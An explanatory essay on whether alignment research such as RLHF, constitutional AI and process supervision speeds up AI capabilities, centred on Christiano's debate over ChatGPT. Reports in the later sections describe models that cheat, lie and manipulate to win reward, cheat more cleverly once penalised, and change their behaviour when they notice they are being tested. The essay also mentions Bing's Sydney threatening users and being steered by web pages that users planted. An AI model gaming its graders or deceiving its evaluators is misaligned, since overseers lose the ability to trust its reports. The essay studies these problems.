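# Does alignment research advance AI capabilities, and should it be screened for that?

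## What it means to call alignment research capabilities-neutral

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to let people check that they do. Its researchers and funders mostly see it as safety work, separate from making AI systems more powerful. Many also treat it as capabilities-neutral, meaning that they expect it not to change the pace of AI progress. Researchers have argued about that assumption since at least 2022, disagreeing both about the facts and about what the phrase means.

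*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) shows the difficulty. It compares GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continued whatever text it received, with InstructGPT, a version the team had trained further on human feedback. The team gave both models a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, as if continuing a page of writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

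The team regarded this as alignment work, and by its own measures the model did behave better. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, and on a standard test of truthfulness it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but its obedience also meant that it produced more of them when the prompt asked for toxic text. The team found no improvement on tests of social bias. InstructGPT was also a much better product. The contractors who rated the outputs preferred it to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that,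 for OpenAI's customers at least, money spent on aligning existing models went further than money spent on training larger ones.

### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the long and expensive stage, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A network that does this well picks up grammar, facts, a fair amount of code and some ability to reason, but no particular tendency to help. Ouyang and colleagues call the pre-training objective misaligned because predicting a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

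Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's outputs on another 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored well with the second model. The ranking and adjusting steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

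All this took little compute compared with pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day. The final InstructGPT training run took 60, less than 2% as much, and Ouyang and colleagues judged that it helped users more than a hundredfold increase in model size.

Much alignment work happens in post-training, on a model that already has most of its abilities. In one of the InstructGPT examples, GPT-3 was asked what a list does in a short program. The printed sample was a useless set of multiple-choice options, but the team noted that GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. GPT-3 already had the ability, and the training made it more dependable.

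Alignment and capabilities research overlap, though. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both, includes proposals to put human feedback into pre-training data. Capabilities work can also help alignment. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso credits pre-training on human text with giving models a fairly innate understanding of human values, which developers of earlier systems didn't know how to teach.

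Alignment can also make a system worse at some tasks. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system aligned. For example, InstructGPT at first scored below GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. Its developers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the last stage of training. The model then scored above GPT-3 on the commonsense test but remained somewhat behind on translation and reading comprehension.

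The alignment tax is negative when alignment improves performance, and InstructGPT's was very negative as measured by the contractors' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had a safety reason for wanting a low tax, because developers may refuse a method that makes their systems worse, leaving the most capable systems unaligned. But a method that developers adopt because it improves the product is, to that extent, also a method for improving products. Pushing the tax below zero therefore encourages adoption, but it also concerns people who worry about the pace of AI progress.

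### General capabilities and side effects

General capabilities are what a system can do across ordinary tasks, such as reasoning, coding, planning and recalling facts. A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities as a side effect of safety work. The term comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which explains it with three imaginary models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to improve its score on some safety measure. She might produce model B, which is safer by that measure and otherwise no more capable, or model C, which is safer and also smarter. The extra intelligence in model C is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that its effect on overall safety is unclear, because a smarter system avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage.

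Hendrycks and Mazeika's most useful example is truthfulness. A researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, by calibrating its confidence to match how often it is right, or by making it honestly report what it holds to be true. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

Capabilities synergy applies the same idea to a whole line of research. It is the degree to which progress in an alignment direction also advances general capabilities, and it can vary a lot between directions.

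Whether InstructGPT resembles model C depends on what counts as a capability. The gain was large if capability means what an ordinary user can get out of the system, but modest, with a small loss on some tests, if it means what an expert can get out of it with careful prompting. Both kinds of gain can affect the pace of progress. Better underlying ability does so directly, while better usability brings in customers and investment.

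In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are good descriptions of AI systems but poor categories for research. Good research often connects fields in ways nobody foresaw, he says, and alignment researchers disagree too deeply about the dangers to agree on which effects are welcome. He adds that most machine-learning research belongs in neither category, since it improves performance on a narrow task and doesn't generalise far. He proposes classifying research instead by whether it studies a system's worst or average behaviour, and whether it examines the system's internals or only its outputs. Thinking in degrees of synergy partly answers his objection because it doesn't force every project into one category, but the degree is still hard to know in advance.

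### Three claims in one phrase

People who treat alignment research as capabilities-neutral may be making any of several claims, and they can easily defend one with evidence for another.

Taken literally, "capabilities-neutral" means that alignment work has no effect on capabilities. InstructGPT is a counterexample to this as a claim about the whole field, but the claim can still be true of a particular method. A researcher can check by measuring general performance alongside safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika do this for anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model has seen before. More accurate models tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy.

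Such a check can't show how other people will later use the method. Ngo points out that techniques for catching an AI system's errors will probably become important for producing training data as well. He also notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, kept even its quite abstract research on the theory of rational agents secret, partly because it might advance capabilities.

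A more modest claim is that the effect exists but is too small to matter. The obvious argument for this is that safety researchers are a small part of a very large field, and most of them aren't trying to speed anything up. Testing the claim requires an estimate of counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner a capability arrives than it would have without a piece of research. By this measure, a minor-looking trick that everyone else would have missed for years could matter more than a big improvement that a rival laboratory would have made the following month.

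*differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong essay, points out a tension in some researchers' views. They are confident that they can improve the reasoning skills that safety work needs, and that AI companies are neglecting these skills. But they may also doubt that they could contribute anything to general capabilities, because companies have spent billions and taken all the easy gains. It is hard to believe both if the reasoning skills overlap with general capabilities.

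The remaining claim is that alignment research does advance capabilities, but that the safety gained is worth the time lost. Benchmarks can't settle whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. Much depends on how much calendar time the unsolved alignment problems need, and on whether hiring more people could substitute for that time. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* treats the overlap as a reason to work on alignment. It recommends the field to capabilities researchers because it has many unexplored problems, and solving some of them also improves capabilities or helps a product to launch.

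Showing that alignment research advanced capabilities disproves the claim that it had no effect on them, but leaves open whether the research was worth doing. Even strong evidence that a project made AI much safer doesn't show that it was neutral. TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people arguing about alignment and capabilities are often really asking whether someone is a good person for doing the research.

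### From Bostrom to the dispute over human feedback

The principle behind this is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He wanted vaccines and sensors to come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before many independent powers could attack with it.

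Bostrom also used the word "neutral", but for developments that help attack and defence equally, not for those that leave the pace of AI progress unchanged. A method that made AI systems much more capable and proportionately safer would be neutral in his sense but would still bring powerful AI closer.

He also did not put AI among the technologies to hold back. In the same passage he argued that getting superintelligence early was desirable, because it would help with other risks and because humanity would have to face its dangers eventually. So the principle alone doesn't make faster AI progress a drawback. That also requires believing that time before powerful AI arrives is useful.

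Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the principle to AI safety research in 2022. They asked researchers to report a method's effects on both general capabilities and safety, and to improve the balance between the two. They suggested that more cautious researchers avoid capabilities externalities altogether. They cited training on human feedback across general tasks as a safety goal with predictable side effects on capabilities, since users prefer smarter models.

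Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered objections they expected. Some researchers say that studying long-term safety problems requires more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many neglected safety problems don't require them, and that the rest of the field will supply the capabilities regardless. Some research teams say that they have the best motives and so must build advanced AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted anyone could count on keeping such a lead, and thought the resources might reduce risk more if they went to safety research.

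The argument became much less abstract at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat assistant trained with RLHF. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, explained why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He stood by the decision and responded to arguments that the research had done more harm than good. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* now warns students that safety research may accidentally accelerate AI capabilities.

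More recently, some researchers have proposed advancing certain capabilities on purpose. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and his co-author Stastny want to bring forward the skills that would let AI systems take over safety work, ideally before those systems reach more dangerous abilities. They accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. The essay *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* opposes such proposals, mainly on the grounds that AI systems are bad at alignment research and AI research for many of the same reasons, including weak reasoning about questions where nobody can check the answer. Work that improves one is therefore likely to improve the other. The essay's author doesn't claim to know that the plan would do net harm, only that it takes on risk that other promising work avoids.

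### Why the question presses in 2026

AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

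On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were doing the same.

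How much six weeks matters depends on how much alignment work is left. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team and now heads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since their models aren't really superhuman yet.

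Anthropic has written a version of the neutrality assumption into its own rules. Freedom Bunker reports that when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it bars that model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The exemption doesn't affect the pace of progress if safety work has no effect on capabilities, but if some of it does, the exemption allows part of the acceleration that the waiting period is supposed to prevent. How much it allows depends on which projects the company counts as safety work.

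## Human feedback and the chat assistants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard it can be to decide which projects count as safety work. OpenAI's alignment researchers developed it for language models as groundwork for safer training methods, and within a few years it was a standard step in building commercial chat assistants. Even people who accept this history disagree about how much the research sped up AI development.

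### From rankings to a trained model

InstructGPT's training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate demonstrations, or answers that about 40 contractors had written. In this step the model still learns to predict the next token, as in pre-training, but on examples of the behaviour the developers want.

Demonstrations are slow to write, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, so the contractors also ranked the model's own answers. They ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

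The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number, *r(x, y)*. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

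Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so the developers can repeat the step many thousands of times. They are looking for a model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

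Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model, which learned from demonstrations. The average is over prompts and the tuned model's answers to them.

The term after the minus sign is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It grows as the tuned model becomes more likely to give answers that the starting model rarely gave, and β sets its weight. The reward model was trained on fairly ordinary answers, so its scores become unreliable on text unlike them. Without the penalty, training can produce odd outputs that score well but that people would dislike. The pre-training text that the InstructGPT team mixed in adds another term to the objective.

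### Why one score serves both safety and usefulness

A contractor may rank an answer low because it ignores the question, invents a fact or insults somebody. The reward model learns from the ranking without the reason for it, and combines all these faults into a single score. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant in whatever ways raise that score, some of which make it safer and some more useful.

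Developers can change the balance between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness through the instructions they give contractors. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The training instructions may partly explain why InstructGPT complied when a prompt asked for toxic text. A company that cared only about sales could use the same algorithm with different instructions.

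Following the user's intention is also both an alignment goal and most of what a customer pays for. The course slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* compare how two models complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both named George W. Bush, but only the model with post-training, Tülu 3 405B, gave something a user would recognise as an answer. It wrote a full sentence, added his dates in office and stopped. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

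### How much each step added in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a 2022 system built on a 2020 model, so its results are dated. They are still useful because Ouyang and colleagues compared the steps of the method separately, at three model sizes. Contractors liked plain GPT-3 least. They liked GPT-3 more when it had a carefully written prompt with examples, and liked a model tuned on demonstrations more still. They most liked the models also trained with reinforcement learning.

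The prompted version of GPT-3 is a fairer comparison than plain GPT-3. People preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to the prompted version's 71% of the time, and to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. A skilled user could therefore already get part of the benefit through prompting, without any new training. The smallest InstructGPT also beat the full GPT-3, a model over a hundred times its size, because it was better at giving people what they had asked for, not because it had more knowledge.

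Tuning the largest model on demonstrations alone took even less compute than the full method: 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or about 0.1% of the compute for pre-training. These figures cover single training runs and exclude the contractors' work and failed experiments.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to recover the losses on standard tests by raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point. This reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores. Mixing in pre-training text worked better because it kept most of what contractors liked, which a product team would also want.

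### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January, and its analysts couldn't recall a consumer internet app growing faster. That month Christiano published a defence of his past work on RLHF. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", that imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that developers had plenty of cruder tricks for fixing obvious problems.

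A commenter on Christiano's post was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's release. The commenter argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and deserved credit for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The commenter thought the release should count as something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

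Christiano replied that the underlying models had improved a lot between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the generation ChatGPT belonged to. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to the product, because OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users, whereas earlier models were for developers, and had made it easy to try. He added that the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

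Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who co-founded the lecture series at which Christiano spoke in November 2026, agrees with the critic on this point. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that when Hinton introduced Christiano to reporters the month before, he said RLHF had enabled the public rollout of chatbots and given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. That is an informed opinion, but OpenAI's use of RLHF doesn't show that it was the only method that would have worked.

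### Two imperfect tests

Commenters on the post found two comparisons that might show what reinforcement learning added. The cleaner one is between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with supervised learning alone, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested real but modest gains on similar tasks, which fits his view that supervised tuning produces most of the improvement.

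By contrast, one commenter had found 002's dialogue unimpressive in several small Turing tests, then tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and thought it clearly better. Another found ChatGPT about as good as 003 and more annoying to use. These are individual users' impressions, and the first compares models that differ in format as well as training.

Even careful scores for 002 and 003 would leave a lot unresolved. OpenAI said that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so 003 may have had better data and other improvements. More importantly, 002 was also trained with human feedback. OpenAI appears to have trained it on the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Some commenters called that a kind of reinforcement learning, while others objected that it was ordinary imitation of selected examples. Either way, the comparison is between two ways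 of using people's ratings. If 002 did nearly as well as 003, then PPO was less important than the critic thought, but collecting human judgements of a model's answers, which was also part of the alignment team's contribution, could still have mattered a great deal.

The other comparison came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chat assistant to its Bing search engine. The assistant, internally named Sydney, became notorious for insulting and threatening users. A comment under Christiano's post drew on guesses by the pseudonymous writer Gwern to argue that Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, the best available alternative to RLHF had produced something commercially unviable. The commenter predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

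Nobody in the discussion could confirm how Microsoft had trained Sydney. One commenter thought the company had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't, although neither of those had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages there to steer it. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Sydney had been running on GPT-4, so its underlying model also differed from ChatGPT's.

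Still, the comparison of 002 and 003 doesn't capture the kind of failure seen with Sydney. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries less about its average answer than about its worst ones, especially when thousands of people will try to provoke it. One commenter, who claimed no special knowledge, guessed that RLHF improves good responses only a little over supervised tuning and does more to prevent bad ones. That would explain how RLHF could bring modest gains on ordinary tasks but have a large effect on what companies are willing to launch. It would also mean that much of RLHF's commercial value came from its safety benefits, which would make it harder to get those benefits without the acceleration.

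To settle the matter, someone would have to tune one base model both ways with equal effort and release both versions to the public through the same interface. The Sydney case falls far short of that. Without such a test, my own reading of the evidence is worth little, but the claim that RLHF was the *only* substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is too strong on either account.

### Would somebody else have built it?

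Even if RLHF made ChatGPT possible, alignment researchers sped up progress only to the extent that they developed RLHF earlier than others would have. Christiano thinks someone was certain to develop it eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and pointed out that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models because GPT-3 worked so well. Christiano thinks Schulman would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without prompting from the alignment team.

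The critic thought Schulman was a poor example because he cared about safety himself, and might have dropped the work if somebody had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to commercialisation. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have dropped it, since he likes making useful things. The critic also argued that OpenAI had GPT-3 for a year and a half before ChatGPT, and that in that time the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually closer to two and a half years, which helps the critic's case.

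DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is only a partial counterexample, because the critic had asked for RLHF teams that didn't come out of Christiano's circle. DeepMind described Sparrow in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists it beside ChatGPT and Claude as a prominent application of the method. But Sparrow's authors included Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for tuning language models before leaving for DeepMind. So by late 2022 the method had spread to at least three laboratories, and people from OpenAI's early effort had helped bring it to the other two. This shows that the idea spread readily, but it is little evidence of how long an unconnected laboratory would have taken to find it.

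Replaceability reduces the benefits of the work as well as the harm. If rivals would have built RLHF a month later, the alignment team gave the world only a month's head start on whatever safety research depends on it. The critic remembered RLHF researchers saying earlier that their work might well not happen otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with a later defence that it was bound to happen. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would go undone. He said his team did it before it had much commercial value so that people could start on the next problem, and that companies would have done it later, when money was at stake. That defence works only if the early research helped safety well before it helped products.

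### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

The critic supported the $10 billion figure with rough arithmetic. It assumed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft, and that the total could vary by about half depending on the year. If the success of particular products explained half of that variation, products would account for $50–125 billion of it. ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that amount to reach $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to the critic for by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

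Christiano at first thought this kind of accounting assigned far too much credit. OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders and the invention of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) had also affected investment, and he thought the combined effects couldn't be many times the total variation in investment. He later noticed a point in the critic's favour. The shares of variance from independent causes must add up to 100%, but the sizes of their effects can add up to more than the total standard deviation, because variance is the square of standard deviation. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

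Christiano and the critic disagreed partly because Christiano hadn't realised how broadly the critic was counting AI investment. Once he did, he was probably willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%. He guessed that this increase would bring AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

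The critic's estimate was higher, at 8–16 weeks, because the critic expected the new money to go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending, and weighted it three to five times as heavily. The critic also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse. After the argument, the two estimates were about a factor of five apart, and both were based more on intuition than on a model of AI progress.

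The inputs were also doubtful. Another commenter pointed out that $50 billion from each of four big technology companies would pay for roughly 55,000 new staff at each, when their entire workforces were between 100,000 and 200,000. This commenter guessed that the total for all the major companies was about $50 billion. An extra $10 billion would raise that total by a fifth, which makes the claimed increase harder to believe and more serious if true.

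These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect. The critic attributed half or more of it to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would attribute much less, given how well he thinks imitation would have done. He made a "wild guess" that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought this put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but outside the top ten.

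Weeks of acceleration may also be the wrong measure of the harm. The critic was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, because both seemed less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and well placed to make regulation harder. Christiano also suspected that new entrants mattered more than the dates. Someone else replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Nobody estimated the size of any of these effects.

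### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people to judge its actions and train it toward the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to fail because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a system might behave well until it was in a position to do serious harm. He had ideas for dealing with these problems, but most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 had the more mundane objection that human judgements cost too much to train on. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection, so that researchers would take the harder problems seriously.

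When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered starting with feedback generated by an algorithm. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that human feedback would be more compelling. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up, and Irving's team finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and stayed until the start of 2021.

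He gives several reasons for thinking the work was worthwhile. Arguments about speculative failures persuade few people until someone has tried the basic method, and researchers learn more from a working system than from predicting how it will break. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. A safety community that avoided everything useful would also have little engineering experience when it needed some. He also thought that if RLHF were held back, faster progress later would offset part of the delay.

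Christiano thinks the most compelling argument against his work is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on approaches that suit small models. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and began working only with later models. He had expected debate and related techniques to get interesting with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. This objection seems to me more damaging than the one about ChatGPT, because it weakens the benefit that was supposed to outweigh the work's downsides.

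He also warned against equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. Work on human feedback needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. He favored work on training models to answer correctly where human overseers can't easily judge the result, on preventing rare but disastrous errors, and on cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. A project that only makes a chatbot more pleasant has no such argument, even if it uses the same algorithm.

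### His view in 2026

Christiano still doubts that RLHF will be enough. He told reporters in October 2026 that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit. His nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, is developing a theoretical alternative, and he put that approach's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

In the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto that November, he described people as being in an escalating conflict with the AI systems they build. The summary at the start of the text that Christiano and Wiblin published says that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026)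 reports that he also said AI systems can notice when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

This criticism applies to more than RLHF, since developers now also reward models for solving problems with checkable answers. But the original objective already had the weakness, because it maximises a score that stands in for what people want, and a more capable model has more ways to raise the score without doing what they want. Christiano said in 2023 that RLHF would make such failures easier to produce and study. Researchers can now study them, as he hoped, but he calls the fixes "promising but partial". According to Patel's summary of his position in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling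 superintelligence.

Christiano's view of how much time matters has also changed. In a footnote to the 2023 post, he wrote that bringing a ChatGPT-style wake-up forward by a week did no major harm, partly because so little was happening in a week of 2018 to reduce the danger. In 2026 he told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

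## Oversight research and the training of reasoning models

Training on human judgements works only as well as the judgements do. A contractor can easily tell whether a story has a frog in it but may miss a subtle error in a long proof, and a model trained on her ratings learns that such errors are acceptable. Scalable oversight is the branch of alignment research that tries to fix this by developing methods for supervising AI work that people can't fully check unaided.

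The safety purpose of oversight research is to keep control of systems that become more capable than their supervisors. But a method for judging difficult work more accurately also gives developers a better training signal, which they can use to build stronger models.

Some alignment researchers have acknowledged that their work could also advance capabilities. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied learning from raters who know about different things. They trained simple simulated bodies on ratings from four artificial raters, each reliable on a different part of the task. When the algorithm sent each question to the most expert rater instead of a random one, the average final score on a walking task rose from 259 to 890. With real people, an algorithm would first have to work out who the expert was. In an appendix on existential risk, they wrote that progress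 on the expertise problem "may generically improve our capability to train ML models using human ...".

### AI feedback guided by written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces some of the human raters with a model. The developers write a short list of principles, the constitution, and use it in two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. The developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

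Anthropic used no human labels for harm, and gave four reasons for wanting a method that didn't need them. It wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and it wanted people to be able to inspect the principles behind a model's behaviour. The other two reasons would appeal to any company selling a chatbot. Anthropic wanted fewer evasive answers, and a way to change the training objective without collecting new labels each time.

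The resulting assistant was fairly harmless without dodging questions. This made it a better assistant, but the improvement is weak evidence about general capabilities such as mathematics or coding.

More recent evidence on AI feedback comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model that works through problems at length before answering. For ordinary chat, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times, and trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. In the last stage of training, which used this reward model among others, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, while its scores on competition mathematics barely changed.

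Those gains probably overstate how well the method works, because both benchmarks use a GPT-4 model as the judge and DeepSeek had collected its preference pairs with ArenaHard's prompt format.

DeepSeek's judge scored helpfulness, and a separate reward model covered safety. The balance between the two depends on what the developers ask for, as it did with the instructions to InstructGPT's contractors. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, doubted that a constitution focused only on helpfulness would hurt capabilities and thought it might improve them.

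### Rewarding each step

Process supervision gives feedback on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final answer.

The safety argument for rewarding a model's reasoning steps is that a model trained on outcomes gets the full reward for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and in the worst case learns to exploit the grading. Rewarding the steps directly encourages reasoning that people have endorsed, which should also be easier for them to follow.

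Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using MATH, a collection of competition maths problems. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to write its solutions one step per line, and human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Labelling was expensive, so the team mostly chose solutions that their best reward model had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model must have missed a mistake in each one. In a smaller test, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

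The finished dataset had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team trained a reward model on it to estimate the probability *pᵢ* that each step is correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimates:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.98 at every step scores about 0.82. If the probability at one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.25, so a single doubtful step is enough to give an otherwise good-looking solution a low score.

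To test the reward model, the team had GPT-4 write many solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and the highest-scoring solution was right 78.2% of the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts this as a capability enhancement and puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%. On questions from science and mathematics exams published after GPT-4's pre-training data was compiled, accuracy was 72.9% with process supervision, 63.8% with outcome supervision, and 61.3% when taking the most common answer.

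The two large reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They used the large process-trained model to label solutions for training smaller models, and changed only the type of feedback. Process supervision produced better results at every dataset size. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equal on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier study's smaller amount of step-by-step feedback.

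They described the result as a negative alignment tax and hoped it would encourage other developers to adopt the method. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* warned against reading too much into the phrase, because alignment work can make AI systems more useful on average even if a safe version of very powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one.

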